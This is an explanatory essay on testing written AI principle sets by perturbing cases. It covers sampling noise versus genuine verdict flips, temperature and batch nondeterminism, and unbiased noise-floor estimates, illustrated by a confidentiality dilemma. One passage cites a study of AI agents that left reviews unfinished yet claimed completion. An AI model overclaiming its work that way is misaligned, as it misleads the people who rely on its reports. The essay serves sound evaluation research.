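# Separating sampling noise from genuine verdict flips when testing written principles for AI

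## What a changed verdict can mean

AI developers increasingly write down how their systems should behave. OpenAI publishes its Model Spec, Anthropic has trained models on a list of principles it calls a constitution, and other companies write safety policies that cover a narrower range of requests. Below, "principle set" means any such body of written rules.

Such rules have to work on cases their writers never thought of, so people test them. Testers usually give a language model the principle set and a description of a case, and ask for a verdict. The model or person giving the verdict is called the judge, and one request that returns one verdict is called a run. OpenAI's own test suite works in a similar way. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes a grading model that receives the Model Spec, a conversation and a short note on what compliance would mean in that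 conversation, and scores the last reply from 1 to 7. It does this five times, and a median of 6 or 7 counts as compliant.

That method requires someone to work out beforehand what a good answer looks like, but another test does not. The tester changes a detail of a case that should make no difference (a perturbation), asks the judge again and compares the two verdicts. If the recorded verdicts differ, the result is an observed flip. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) did this with posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. They changed the weather or the time of day, or added one irrelevant sentence, and asked the models again who was at fault. Their models judged without a set of written principles, but the same procedure can be used when the request includes one.

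Suppose a set of principles includes a rule to keep what a friend tells you in confidence unless silence would expose someone to serious harm. Maya, a librarian, tells a friend that she has fainted twice this month and asks the friend to keep it quiet. A week later, Maya's brother asks the friend whether anything is wrong. The judge must answer "keep" or "tell", and it answers "keep". The tester then changes only Maya's job, from librarian to accountant, and asks again. This time the judge answers "tell".

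### Why the rules come under suspicion

A tester who sees this will probably suspect the rules first, because of how people write them. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) lists edge cases and ambiguities among the reasons for revisions. It also describes illustrating the rules with a fairly small number of examples, often hard ones near a decision boundary. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, produced hard cases in bulk by having models write requests that force a choice between two values, such as a demand for a punchy promise without caveats that moving to the cloud will halve a company's IT costs.

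Drafters are right to work from hard cases, since they learn very little from easy ones. But every hard case includes details unrelated to its difficulty, and a drafter can build those into the rule by mistake. The legal scholar Schauer made this complaint about courts in *Do Cases Make Bad Law?* (2006). A court that makes a rule while deciding a dispute tends to treat that dispute as typical of everything the rule will cover, because it is the one in front of the court. If the dispute is unusual, a rule made to fit it works badly for the others.

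Statisticians call the general problem overfitting. The philosopher Williamson (2023), in *Overfitting and Degrees of Freedom*, illustrates it with curve fitting. Given n measurements, there is always a polynomial of degree n − 1 or lower that passes through all of them, including the wrong ones, but it will almost certainly miss the next measurement. Williamson thinks philosophers have done something similar when defining words like "know". They add a condition to handle a counterexample, and the longer definition then fails on a new case.

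This could happen to the rule about confidences. Suppose that last year the drafters considered a bookkeeper who had told a friend in confidence that she was hiding her clients' losses from them. They decided, rightly, that the friend should tell, and they added a sentence saying that secrets confided by people who look after other people's money deserve less protection. The sentence gives the right verdict on the bookkeeper. But the reason for telling was the harm to the clients, which the serious-harm exception already covered. The new sentence is based on her job instead, so it also applies to Maya the accountant, whose fainting has nothing to do with money.

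This is why testers treat a flip after an irrelevant change as a sign of overfitting. Changing an incidental detail of the case changes the verdict if the rule depends on that detail rather than on the features that decided the original case.

A verdict can stay the same even when the rules are faulty. If the tester had changed Maya from a librarian to a florist, the bad sentence would not have applied and the rules would have looked fine. *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (Kilov, Yanik Guyot and colleagues, 2026) makes the general point that a stress test needs perturbations that could plausibly change the answer, because stability under a feeble one is weak evidence. A verdict can also change when nothing is wrong with the rules.

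### Five sources of the same flip

A verdict may change because of random variation between runs, since a judge can answer an identical request differently each time. If this judge answers "keep" nine times in ten, whatever Maya does for a living, a tester who asks once about the librarian and once about the accountant may still get two different verdicts. The tester can check for this by repeating the request unchanged. The rate at which verdicts differ across these repetitions is the noise floor. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) repeats the request ten times per item with a fixed judge, and *Jagged Judges* (2026) uses such repetitions as a baseline for interpreting its other tests.

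The case may also be borderline, meaning that the verdict is nearly tied. Thoughtful people could disagree about whether fainting twice is a "serious harm" or a sign of one, and a judge may be almost evenly split. Nearly any change to the wording can then change the verdict, and the word "accountant" may have a real effect that is no larger than a comma's. Near-ties and random variation usually occur together, because an evenly split judge varies most from run to run, but they call for different responses. More runs will average out the randomness, but they won't settle whether fainting counts as serious harm. Somebody has to decide that or accept that the rule leaves the question open.

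The text itself can also cause a verdict to change. If the principle set includes the bookkeeper sentence, a reader who applies the rules faithfully will always answer "keep" for the librarian and "tell" for the accountant. In that case the judge has applied the rules correctly, and the flip is text-caused.

Suppose we delete that sentence and the judge still reliably answers "tell" for the accountant. Its explanation might be that an accountant who faints could make errors in a client's tax return, which it classes as serious harm, but the explanation doesn't consider what errors a librarian could make. The rules don't call for this difference, so the flip is application-caused, and rewriting the rules would address the wrong problem. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) uses legal theory to draw much the same distinction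 between ambiguity that enters when people write a rule vaguely or inconsistently and ambiguity that enters when a well-formed rule is applied to particular facts. The distinction isn't always clear. The judge could stretch "serious harm" to cover a tax return partly because the drafters never defined it, and one judge's verdicts can't show how much of the flip comes from the drafting and how much from the judge.

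Finally, the tester may be at fault. If Maya is changed to a school bus driver, "tell" becomes a very reasonable verdict, because a driver who faints at the wheel could kill the children on board, and the exception is meant for exactly this kind of risk. A script that swaps occupations at random would still record the changed verdict as a failure. Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026), in *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, ask that verdicts hold steady while the relevant features stay the same and respond when those features change.

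So somebody has to check that each perturbation is morally irrelevant, rather than checking "occupation" once as a category. Changing the librarian to an accountant doesn't affect the correct verdict, but changing the librarian to a bus driver does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism* describes a stronger view, that any feature may count in favour of an act in one case, against it in another, and not at all in a third. A tester doesn't need to accept that view, because a rule with a harm exception already makes a job matter whenever the job is what puts people in danger.

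Most published checks are human audits. van Nuenen and Sachdeva had two reviewers check whether 100 altered dilemmas kept the core conflict, changed only the intended feature, and still read naturally. They treated one group of edits separately because the added text, such as "most people I talked to say I overreacted," might count as evidence, and a changed verdict could be a sensible response to it.

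Libert and colleagues define relevance relative to whatever target the system is supposed to follow. This suits their purpose, which is to find out whether a system has any coherent policy at all, but it causes a problem when these audits test a set of principles. If the checkers consult the rules under test, the bookkeeper sentence makes accountancy relevant, and they exclude the flip it causes from the results as legitimate. The checkers have to judge the pair of cases on its merits, preferably before they have seen the rules.

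### Three things people call a flip

Telling these sources apart requires knowing the verdict probability, which a single run cannot provide. The verdict probability is the share of runs in which a judge would give a stated verdict if the same request were repeated without end. If the judge would answer "keep" to the librarian version in 95% of those runs, its verdict probability for "keep" is 0.95. Testers can only estimate this number. A tester who gets "keep" in 18 runs out of 20 has an estimate of 0.9, which could be off by a fair amount. The verdict probability also depends on the combination of judge, instructions and settings, so changing any of them may change it.

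With that in hand, it becomes clear that people use "flip" for three different things.

A reported flip often means that two single verdicts differ. *When Noise Fabricates Bias* (2026) counts flips this way, comparing each judge's decision on a noisy text with the same judge's decision on the clean one, and states that the count measures stability, not correctness. The paper also argues that using each judge as its own baseline removes the judge's ordinary inconsistency, which seems too strong. The baseline removes standing differences between judges, but a single decision on the clean text is as subject to chance as a single decision on the noisy text, and the comparison is affected by the randomness in both.

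Others take a changed verdict to mean a shift in the verdict's probability. Libert and colleagues call this probability the "verdict rate". They run each version of an ambiguous scenario 100 times and compare the rates across paraphrases.

The remaining meaning is a change in the judge's most likely verdict, from mostly "keep" to mostly "tell". From here on, "genuine flip" means this kind of change. Researchers approximate the most likely verdict by taking the majority over repeated runs. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) uses the majority verdict from 50 runs as its reference. Some comparisons mix these meanings, as when van Nuenen and Sachdeva compare the verdict on an altered case with the most common verdict from three runs of the original.

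The size of a shift in probability can be a poor guide to whether the most likely verdict has changed. Suppose two judges each read both versions of Maya's case.

| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of "keep", librarian | 0.95 | 0.52 |
| Probability of "keep", accountant | 0.70 | 0.48 |
| Shift | 0.25 | 0.04 |
| Most likely verdict changes? | No | Yes |
| Chance that two single runs differ, librarian both times | 9.5% | 49.9% |
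| Chance that two single runs differ, one of each version | 32.0% | 50.1% |

Judge A shows no genuine flip, because "keep" remains its most likely verdict. But if a thousand people brought it each version, it would advise about 50 of them to give away the librarian's secret and about 300 to give away the accountant's. A tester who looked only at majority verdicts would miss this difference. Judge B does show a genuine flip, but the change of job alters its advice to only about 40 people in a thousand.

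The last two rows show that with Judge B, a tester who compares one run of each version will see a flip half the time, and would see one just as often if Maya's job hadn't been changed. Taking the majority of three runs barely helps, since at a probability of 0.52 the majority is "keep" only 53% of the time. Readers therefore learn little from the statement that a verdict flipped, and a good deal more from the two probabilities and some indication of how many runs they are based on.

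### What each mistake costs

Suppose the rules are sound and the judge answers "keep" with probability 0.9 on both versions of every case. A single run on each version will then produce different verdicts 18% of the time (2 × 0.9 × 0.1). A tester who tries fifty pairs of cases should expect about nine flips, none of them caused by the rules. If the drafters respond to each flip with a new clause, they add nine clauses that the text didn't need, and each one may overfit. The new clauses will also seem to work, because any of those pairs will agree 82% of the time when rerun, even if the edit did nothing.

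Williamson calls a method error-fragile if a single mistaken observation can do lasting damage. He imagines a scientific community that permanently rejects a theory at the first report against it, and so is in serious danger of eventually rejecting a true one. A drafting team that rewrites a rule after every flip runs the same risk. It can do a different kind of damage in the bus driver case by editing the harm exception until occupation no longer affects the verdict and the children no longer count.

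The opposite mistake, dismissing a genuine flip as noise, is easier to make because language models are always noisy. Suppose a test has two hundred pairs with the same 18% background, and the bookkeeper sentence affects only four of them, lowering the probability of "keep" from 0.9 to 0.1. The tester should expect about 39 flips, compared with 36 for a sound set of principles. That total would not look unusual, so the sentence would stay in, and the judge would continue advising people to reveal the secrets of accountants, bank tellers and club treasurers about nine times in ten.

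## Why the same request gets different verdicts, and which decoding settings to use

The 18% background in those examples comes from the way language models write. A model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Before each token, it scores every token in its vocabulary. The software running the model turns these scores into probabilities and picks a token. Decoding settings, which the tester can usually change, control how the software picks.

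### From scores to a verdict

The formula that turns scores into probabilities is called the softmax. If token i has the score z_i, its probability is

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary and T is a setting called the temperature.

Suppose the judge must answer in one word, and only "keep" and "tell" have any real chance. The odds of "keep" are then exp(gap / T), where gap is the score of "keep" minus the score of "tell" and T is the temperature. A gap of 2.2 gives odds of about 9 to 1 at temperature 1, which is a verdict probability of 0.9. Halving the temperature to 0.5 squares the odds to about 81 to 1, while doubling it to 2 reduces them to their square root, about 3 to 1. At temperature 0 the formula would divide by zero, so the software takes the token with the highest score, which is called greedy decoding.

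| Probability of "keep" at temperature 1 | At 0.5 | At 0.1 | At 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.52 | 0.54 | 0.69 | 1 |
| 0.70 | 0.84 | 0.9998 | 1 |
| 0.90 | 0.99 | above 0.9999 | 1 |

At any temperature above 0, the software picks a token at random in proportion to the probabilities, so a judge whose probability of "keep" is 0.9 answers "tell" in about one run out of ten. Another setting, top-p, limits the draw to the most likely tokens, up to a set total probability. With top-p at 0.95, a judge whose probability of "keep" is 0.96 will never answer "tell".

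Many judges write out some reasoning before they give a verdict, which adds another source of variation. Each token depends on all the tokens before it, so a chance word choice early on can change the rest of the reasoning. The verdict probability is then an average over all the reasoning the judge might have written. Suppose that in 70% of runs the judge treats Maya's fainting as something for her doctor, after which "keep" has a probability of 0.99. In the other 30% the judge dwells on what could happen if she fainted on a staircase, after which "keep" has a probability of 0.03. The overall probability of "keep" is 0.7 × 0.99 + 0.3 × 0.03, or about 0.70. In each run, the reasoning almost completely determines the verdict, but across runs the verdicts still split about 70 to 30.

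A judge that reasons can still be quite consistent. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) used Claude Opus 4.8 to decide whether AI agents that had left a review unfinished admitted it, didn't mention it, or claimed to have finished. The judge received each input eight times and gave the same verdict all eight times in 705 of 774 cases. A single verdict matched the majority 97.7% of the time. Most of the split cases depended on whether the agent had claimed complete coverage or only failed to mention a gap.

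### Why temperature 0 still varies

On most commercial services, the same request can give different text even under greedy decoding, which involves no random draw. This happens because computers store scores to a limited number of digits and round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. With three significant digits, 1000 + 4 rounds to 1000, and adding another 4 leaves it there. Adding the two 4s first gives 1000 + 8, which rounds to 1010.

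*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, attributes differences in rounding between identical requests mainly to changes in batch size. Servers process many users' requests together in a batch, and the routines that do the arithmetic, called kernels, split up their sums differently for batches of different sizes. This changes the order of the additions, and with it the rounding. Batch size depends on how busy the server is, so a tester can send an identical request twice and get different rounding because more people were using the service the second time. The paper rejects the popular explanation that the main cause is the unpredictable order in which the many parallel cores of a graphics processor (GPU) finish their work, since repeating one matrix multiplication a thousand times on the same data gives exactly the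 same result each time.

The company measured the effect by asking a large open model, Qwen3-235B, to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0. It got 80 distinct completions, and the most common one appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". The company then switched to kernels that add in the same order whatever the batch size, and all 1,000 completions came out the same. The new kernels were slower. On a separate workload with a smaller model, an improved deterministic version took 42 seconds, compared with 26 for the standard software.

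A judge that reasons for a thousand tokens before its verdict has many more chances to diverge between runs than one that answers in its first word. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* found the problem most pronounced in reasoning models, where a rounding difference in an early token can grow into a different chain of thought. It also found that changing the number or version of the GPUs could change the output, so a tester who switches machines halfway through may introduce flips unrelated to the cases.

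Testers who run an open model on their own hardware can get exact repeatability if they accept slower inference. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes adding the batch-invariant approach to SGLang, an open-source program for serving models. Customers of a hosted service usually don't have this option. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026) quotes a warning in Anthropic's documentation that identical inputs may produce different outputs at temperature 0, and reports that hosted services don't guarantee determinism.

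Rounding affects some verdicts more than others. In *Beyond Reproducibility*, Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) measured token probabilities instead of comparing finished text. They tested four open models on four types of GPU, ran each configuration 50 times, and varied the batch size from 2 to 16. Token probabilities near 0 or 1 varied negligibly, while those between about 0.2 and 0.8 varied significantly, with much the same pattern for every model and GPU. Rounding disturbed the scores by similar amounts everywhere, but the softmax turns the same disturbance into a much larger change in a middling probability than in an extreme one. If rounding widened the gap between the scores for "keep" and "tell" by 0.1, a probability of 0.50 would become 0.525, while 0.99 would become only 0.991.

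Probabilities move throughout that range, but greedy verdicts change only in a narrower one. A judge that gives "keep" a probability of 0.70 may drift by a percentage point or two between runs, but "keep" stays ahead, so greedy decoding picks it every time. If the judge answers in one word, its greedy verdict is at risk only when the top two options are nearly tied. If it writes out its reasoning first, a near-tie between two words anywhere in the text may be enough to change the verdict.

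On hosted services, some judges change their verdicts on the same request far more often than others. *Pinned and Still Unstable* ran its judges at temperature 0 on one cloud platform and found that Claude Haiku 4.5 changed 0.13% of its verdicts on a standard set of user requests, Gemini 2.5 Pro 4.9%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 between 5% and 10%. The changes were concentrated in a minority of items. On items where Gemini's verdict ever changed, it did so in about 40% of runs. The study did not isolate the causes, so rounding is a likely explanation but not an established one. Nobody can tell in advance how stable a judge will be, so the test has to measure the noise floor even at temperature 0.

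### What temperature 0 hides

Even a repeatable greedy judge shows only which verdict is more probable, so a tester who relies on it misses the same things as one who looks only at majority verdicts. If changing Maya's job lowers the probability of "keep" from 0.51 to 0.49, a greedy one-word judge flips every time. If the change lowers it from 0.95 to 0.55, the judge answers "keep" both times and the tester records no effect.

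Testing at temperature 0 also misleads people about which cases deserve attention. Imagine a hundred cases whose probabilities of "keep" are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and a change of job that lowers each probability by 0.02. At temperature 0, about two verdicts flip and the other 98 stay the same. All hundred cases are equally sensitive to the change, and those two flip only because their probabilities started slightly above one half. But a drafter who saw only the verdicts would naturally study those two to find out what makes them sensitive.

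Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the statistical version of this argument. The example is a true/false test on which the model answers each question with a single token. At temperature 1, the model's chance of being right is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across questions, with a mean of 1/2 and a variance of 1/12. Scoring one sampled answer per question adds another 1/6 from random sampling, for a total variance of 1/4. Asking each question K times and averaging the scores reduces the total to 1/12 + 1/(6K). Four answers per question bring it down to 1/8, and more answers bring it closer to 1/12.

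At temperature 0, every chance above one half becomes 1 and every chance below it becomes 0. This removes the sampling noise within each question but raises the variance between questions from 1/12 to 1/4, and repetition can't reduce that variance. On a test of 100 questions, the average score would have a standard error of 5 percentage points, compared with 2.9 at temperature 1 with enough repetitions to average out the sampling noise.

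Here the mean stayed at 1/2. Miller's second example spreads the chances between 1/3 and 1, so the true mean is 2/3 and the variance is 1/27. Three quarters of the questions have a chance above 1/2, so at temperature 0 the mean score rises to 3/4 and the variance to 3/16, about five times as large. The estimate becomes biased as well as noisier. Miller therefore advises against lowering the temperature to reduce variance, but makes an exception for testers who want to know how the model behaves at the lower temperature.

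When a judge reasons before giving its verdict, greedy decoding may miss the most likely verdict, because it picks the most likely next token at each step and never compares whole answers. Suppose 40% of a judge's reasoning texts open with "Fainting" and end in "keep", while three other openings, at 20% each, all end in "tell". Greedy decoding always starts with "Fainting" and answers "keep", although 60% of sampled runs end in "tell". *The Good, The Bad, and The Greedy* (Song, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports a real case with a small model of that period. On a school maths question about karate lessons, the model's greedy answer was right, but 89% of its 128 sampled answers were wrong.

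A perfectly repeatable judge can still be influenced by irrelevant details. Shaik, Villuri and Doboli (2026), in *Will the Judge Flip?*, had four small open models decide which of two answers was better, using greedy decoding on the researchers' own GPUs. When they repeated 100 of the prompts unchanged, none of the judges changed any verdicts. When they swapped the order of the two answers, the judges changed 47, 19, 30 and 43 verdicts out of 100.

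Identical runs gave identical verdicts, so the swap must have caused every one of those changes. But the greedy verdicts can't show whether the swap moved the probability of a typical verdict from 0.9 to 0.1 or from 0.51 to 0.49. One result in the study suggests that the judges handled many of these cases poorly. In the full set of 534 pairs, the original verdict agreed with the reference answer on 60–69% of the pairs where the verdict stayed the same after the swap, but on only 47–51% of those where it changed.

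Lowering the temperature doesn't remove this kind of sensitivity. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) measured how unstable two Qwen3 models' preferences between pairs of answers were. On the harder questions, the smaller model's instability score was 0.379 at temperatures of both 0.1 and 0.9. Answer order may also explain part of the variation in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, which randomized the order in each trial. Its judges departed from their own majority verdict in 13.3% and 13.9% of runs at temperature 1, and still varied at temperature 0. A tester who offers the judge a choice of "keep" or "tell" should put each word first in half the runs of both the original and the perturbed case.

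### Choosing a setting

Greedy runs take the least compute, and if the judge answers in one word, a single greedy run shows its most likely verdict. If that verdict has a probability of 0.52, a tester would need well over a thousand sampled runs to identify it with any confidence. Average scores also often change little between greedy and sampled runs. *M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026) compared temperature 0 with the default setting on a yes/no grammar task, and for four of five models the two averages were equivalent within a margin of five percentage points. Greedy runs are therefore reasonable for a quick check that an edit to the rules hasn't broken anything obvious. They are a poor basis for deciding whether a particular flip matters, because that depends on the probability of each verdict, which greedy runs don't show.

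The tester can instead calculate the verdict's probability from the token scores, if the service returns them. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) adds up the probabilities of all the tokens that express one verdict and divides by the total for both verdicts. Suppose the probabilities are 0.52 for "keep", 0.20 for "Keep", 0.15 for "tell" and 0.03 for "Tell", with the remaining 0.10 on other words. The probability of a "keep" verdict is then 0.72 / 0.90, or 0.80. This takes one request, whereas a hundred sampled runs would estimate the same figure with a standard error of about 0.04. Miller recommends the method wherever the model can answer without reasoning first. It would show that the move from 0.95 to 0.55, which leaves the more likely verdict unchanged, is much larger than the move from 0.51 to 0.49, which flips it.

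But the probability is only meaningful if the judge was about to give its verdict at that point. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *The First Token Is Not the Verdict*, found that three Qwen3 judges began with something other than a verdict on 12% to 49% of pairs. Forcing a reading from the first token on those pairs usually returned whichever answer came first in the prompt. Across 924 such pairs, swapping the order of the answers flipped the forced reading 89.7% of the time, compared with 47.5% when the judge could finish writing. This error would greatly inflate a count of flips, but a check of accuracy alone could miss it, because accuracy moved by less than one point in seven of ten conditions. Villuri and colleagues recommend reporting how often the judge leads with a verdict token. Two other judges they tested, Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-3.5-mini, began with something else on under 3%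 of pairs.

Reading token scores also fails when the judge reasons before giving its verdict. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) tried to use the verdict token's probability to see whether another verdict had been nearly as likely, but the reasoning had already reached a conclusion and the verdict token only repeated it. A tester could average the probability over many sampled reasoning texts, but if each probability is close to 0 or 1, this is hardly better than counting verdicts.

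Repeated sampling at the deployed setting should be the default for most tests. That setting is the temperature, top-p, reasoning effort and answer format that the judge, or the assistant it stands in for, will use in practice. If people will get their advice from a model at temperature 1, the probabilities at temperature 1 determine how many of them get bad advice. Repeated sampling works with any judge, including one that reasons at length, and its results include any variation that rounding adds. Its drawback is that it takes many runs, because a handful gives only a rough estimate. If the deployed setting is temperature 0, the tester should use that and, on a hosted service, still repeat the runs.

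Burkert and colleagues found that several reasoning models do not accept a temperature of 0 when reasoning is on. They left the parameter out for these models and kept the results in the temperature-0 column, marked with an asterisk. A published "temperature 0" result may therefore come from a sampled run. *SLMJury* (2026) reports that models which always reason could not produce valid output under greedy decoding, and ran its reasoning judges at a temperature of 0.6 and a top-p of 0.95. For these models, the tester should sample at the recommended setting and report it.

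A fixed seed cannot replace these measures. The seed determines the sequence of random numbers, so it has no effect at temperature 0, and it does not control rounding at any temperature. Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*, fixed the seed and set the temperature to 0 for five models of that time, and accuracy on some tasks still differed by up to 15% across ten runs. Above temperature 0, a fixed seed can mislead the tester. On a fully deterministic server, twenty runs with the same seed produce identical text, and a tester who counts them as twenty observations will conclude that the judge is certain. Each repetition needs its own seed, which the tester can record so that others can reproduce the set.

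## Measuring the noise floor and subtracting it correctly

Once a tester has several runs of both versions of a case, they need to work out how many of the flips would have happened anyway. The obvious method often gives the wrong answer, and sometimes the wrong sign. In that method, the tester measures how often the judge disagrees with itself on the original case, then subtracts that from the observed flip rate.

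### Expected flips for a yes/no verdict

Let p be the probability of "keep" on the original case and q the probability of "keep" on the perturbed one. Two runs on the original differ if one returns "keep" and the other "tell", which happens at the rate

2p(1 − p)

This is the noise floor of the original. The floor of the perturbed case is 2q(1 − q). If the tester runs each version once, the two verdicts differ at the rate

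p(1 − q) + q(1 − p)

When the perturbation has no effect, q equals p and all three rates are the same. When it has an effect, the tester should subtract the average of the two floors:

p(1 − q) + q(1 − p) − [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] = (p − q)²

The excess flip rate is therefore the square of the shift in probability. For Judge A in the first table, whose probability of "keep" fell from 0.95 to 0.70, single runs of the two versions differ 32% of the time. The noise floors are 9.5% and 42%, which average 25.75%, so the excess is 6.25 percentage points, or 0.25 squared.

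Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Instability Floors*, derive the same result for audits that change a patient's race, sex or insurance and check whether a clinical AI system changes its decision. They point out that a small effect adds little to the flip rate. Suppose a bad sentence in the principle set lowers the probability of a "keep" verdict from 0.9 to 0.8 for accountants. One more accountant in ten has a secret given away, but the flip rate is 26%, compared with an average floor of 25%. A flip rate close to the floor is therefore weak evidence that a perturbation had no effect.

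Over many cases, the excess is the average of the squared shifts. An excess of one point could mean that every case shifted by 10 points, or that one case in a hundred went from always "keep" to always "tell" while the rest did not change. A drafter would respond differently to each, so the tester should also look at the estimated probabilities case by case.

If the judge can choose among more than two verdicts, let p_k and q_k be the probabilities of verdict k on the two versions. Two runs on the original differ at the rate 1 − Σ p_k², one run of each version at 1 − Σ p_k q_k, and the excess is

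½ Σ (p_k − q_k)²

Suppose the judge can also answer "ask Maya first". Its probabilities for "keep", "tell" and "ask" are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 for the librarian, and 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3 for the accountant. The floors are 46% and 62%, which average 54%. The observed flip rate is 58%, so the excess is 4 points.

### The error from using only the original's floor

A tester who already has repeated runs of the original may be tempted to skip repeating the perturbed case. Subtracting the original's floor alone leaves

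(q − p)(1 − 2p)

which can be too large, too small or negative. For Judge A it gives 22.5 points when the correct excess is 6.25. The accountant version is much noisier than the librarian version, and this method counts the extra noise as an effect.

The error can also hide an effect. If p is 0.6 and q is 0.9, single runs of the two versions differ 42% of the time. The original's floor is 48%, so subtracting it alone gives an excess of −6 points. The perturbed version's floor is only 18%, so the average floor is 33% and the correct excess is 9 points. The perturbation made the judge's verdicts more consistent, but the tester would conclude that it had made no difference.

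When p is one half, the original-only method always gives an excess of zero. If a judge is evenly split about the librarian and certain about the accountant, its verdicts on the two versions would differ half the time. The original's floor is also one half, so the method gives zero when the correct excess is 25 points. Hard cases are the most likely to have a p near one half, so the method fails on the cases testers most want to study.

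### Estimating the rates from a limited number of runs

In practice, the tester has to estimate these rates from counts. Suppose each version gets n runs, and the judge answers "keep" k times on the original and m times on the perturbed case. The original's floor is the share of pairs of runs that disagree:

k(n − k) / [n(n − 1)/2]

This estimator is unbiased, which means that its average over many repetitions of the test would equal 2p(1 − p). The same formula with m in place of k gives the other floor. For the observed flip rate, the tester compares every run of the original with every run of the perturbed case:

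[k(n − m) + m(n − k)] / n²

If ten runs of each version give 9 "keep" verdicts for the librarian and 6 for the accountant, the noise floors are 9/45 and 24/45, or 20% and 53.3%. Their average is 36.7%. The observed flip rate is 42/100, so the estimated excess is 5.3 percentage points.

Squaring the difference between the observed shares is simpler but overestimates the excess on average, because chance alone pushes the two shares apart. Here it gives (0.9 − 0.6)², or 9 points. If the true probability were 0.9 on both versions, the true excess would be zero, but the squared difference from ten runs of each would average 1.8 points.

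The unbiased estimate for a single case is often negative. For example, if each version gets nine "keep" verdicts in ten runs, the estimate is −2 points. Testers should include negative values when averaging over cases, because replacing them with zero makes the average too high. Each version needs at least two runs, because disagreement within a version can only be measured by comparing one run with another.

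### Counting flips in each direction

The squaring happens because a flip count treats a change from "keep" to "tell" the same as a change from "tell" to "keep". If the tester counts them separately, the first kind occurs at the rate p(1 − q) and the second at q(1 − p), and the difference between these rates is exactly p − q. Judge A goes from "keep" to "tell" in 28.5% of pairs and from "tell" to "keep" in 3.5%, a difference of 25 percentage points.

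The exact McNemar test uses this asymmetry. It uses only the pairs that flipped and checks whether they split between the two directions as evenly as coin tosses would. Bellibatlu and colleagues simulated 300 cases with one run of each version, raising the probability of one answer by 10 points. The flip rate was 12.2% and the noise floor 11.5%, a difference few people would notice, but the test detected the shift in 94% of simulations.

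With half the cases shifted upward and half downward, the directional test detected the change only 5% of the time, because the effects cancelled. Testers should therefore use this test when they expect verdicts to move in a particular direction. The bookkeeper sentence can only push verdicts on accountants toward "tell", so the test suits it. A change in the weather has no expected direction, so the excess flip rate is safer there.

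### How large floors are in practice

The same paper reports noise floors from FairMedAgent, a test system in which a model handles a fictional patient from triage to paperwork. The researchers ran each of 16 cases ten times without changing anything, and recorded six yes/no decisions per run. On the main model, which the software identified as Claude Haiku 4.5, 8.7% of pairs of runs disagreed. They repeated this with five other models, using six runs for one and ten for the rest.

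| Decision | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Lowest of six models | Highest of six models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move to intensive care | 2.2% | 0% | 6.2% |
| Prescribe any opioid | 2.5% | 1.3% | 11.1% |
| Refer to another service | 7.5% | 0% | 44.4% |
| Rate as high urgency | 7.6% | 0% | 43.9% |
| Admit to hospital | 14.2% | 3.5% | 31.2% |
| Advise caution over controlled drugs | 17.9% | 10.4% | 20.0% |
| All six | 8.7% | 2.5% | 23.7% |

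These figures are rough because they come from only 16 cases. The 95% interval for Haiku's caution decision runs from 6.4% to 29.6%. But the differences between models are large, and no obvious property of a model predicted them. Of the two smallest models of known size, the one with 4 billion parameters had the lowest overall floor and the one with 3.8 billion had the highest. A tester therefore can't use a floor measured on another judge or assume a round number.

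The caution decision is the most interesting one for people who write rules. It was the only decision on which every model gave inconsistent answers at least 10% of the time, and the only one for which the researchers describe giving the models no criteria. They say they cannot tell whether the decision is truly contested or whether the models interpreted an undefined term differently from run to run. If the second explanation is right, some of what looks like sampling noise comes from the text. A judge that gives different answers on whether fainting is a "serious harm" may be reacting to the missing definition, so a high noise floor on cases that depend on one term is a reason to check how the text defines it.

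Haiku gave the same answer all ten times on 75 of the 96 combinations of case and decision, so the entire noise floor came from the other 21. Subtracting a floor measured on one set of cases from the flips measured on another may therefore give a meaningless result, especially if one set contains more hard cases.

### Computing the floor the same way as the flips

The formulas above compare one run with one run. Many tests instead take the majority verdict of several runs, or count a case as unstable if any of its runs disagree, and each of these rules has its own noise floor. The table below assumes a judge whose probability of "keep" is 0.8 on both versions, so every difference is noise.

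| What the tester compares | How often it differs |
|---|---|
| Two single runs | 32% |
| Three runs, counted as differing unless unanimous | 48% |
| One fresh run against the majority of three | 26% |
| The majority of three against another majority of three | 19% |
| The majority of five against another majority of five | 11% |

Suppose a tester runs the altered case once and compares the verdict with the majority verdict from three runs of the original, as van Nuenen and Sachdeva did with their Reddit dilemmas. If the alteration has no real effect, the flip rate will still be about 26%. Subtracting the 48% in the second row as the noise floor would give an excess of −22 points and could hide even a large effect. To get the correct floor, the tester would compare a fresh run of the unchanged case with a three-run majority.

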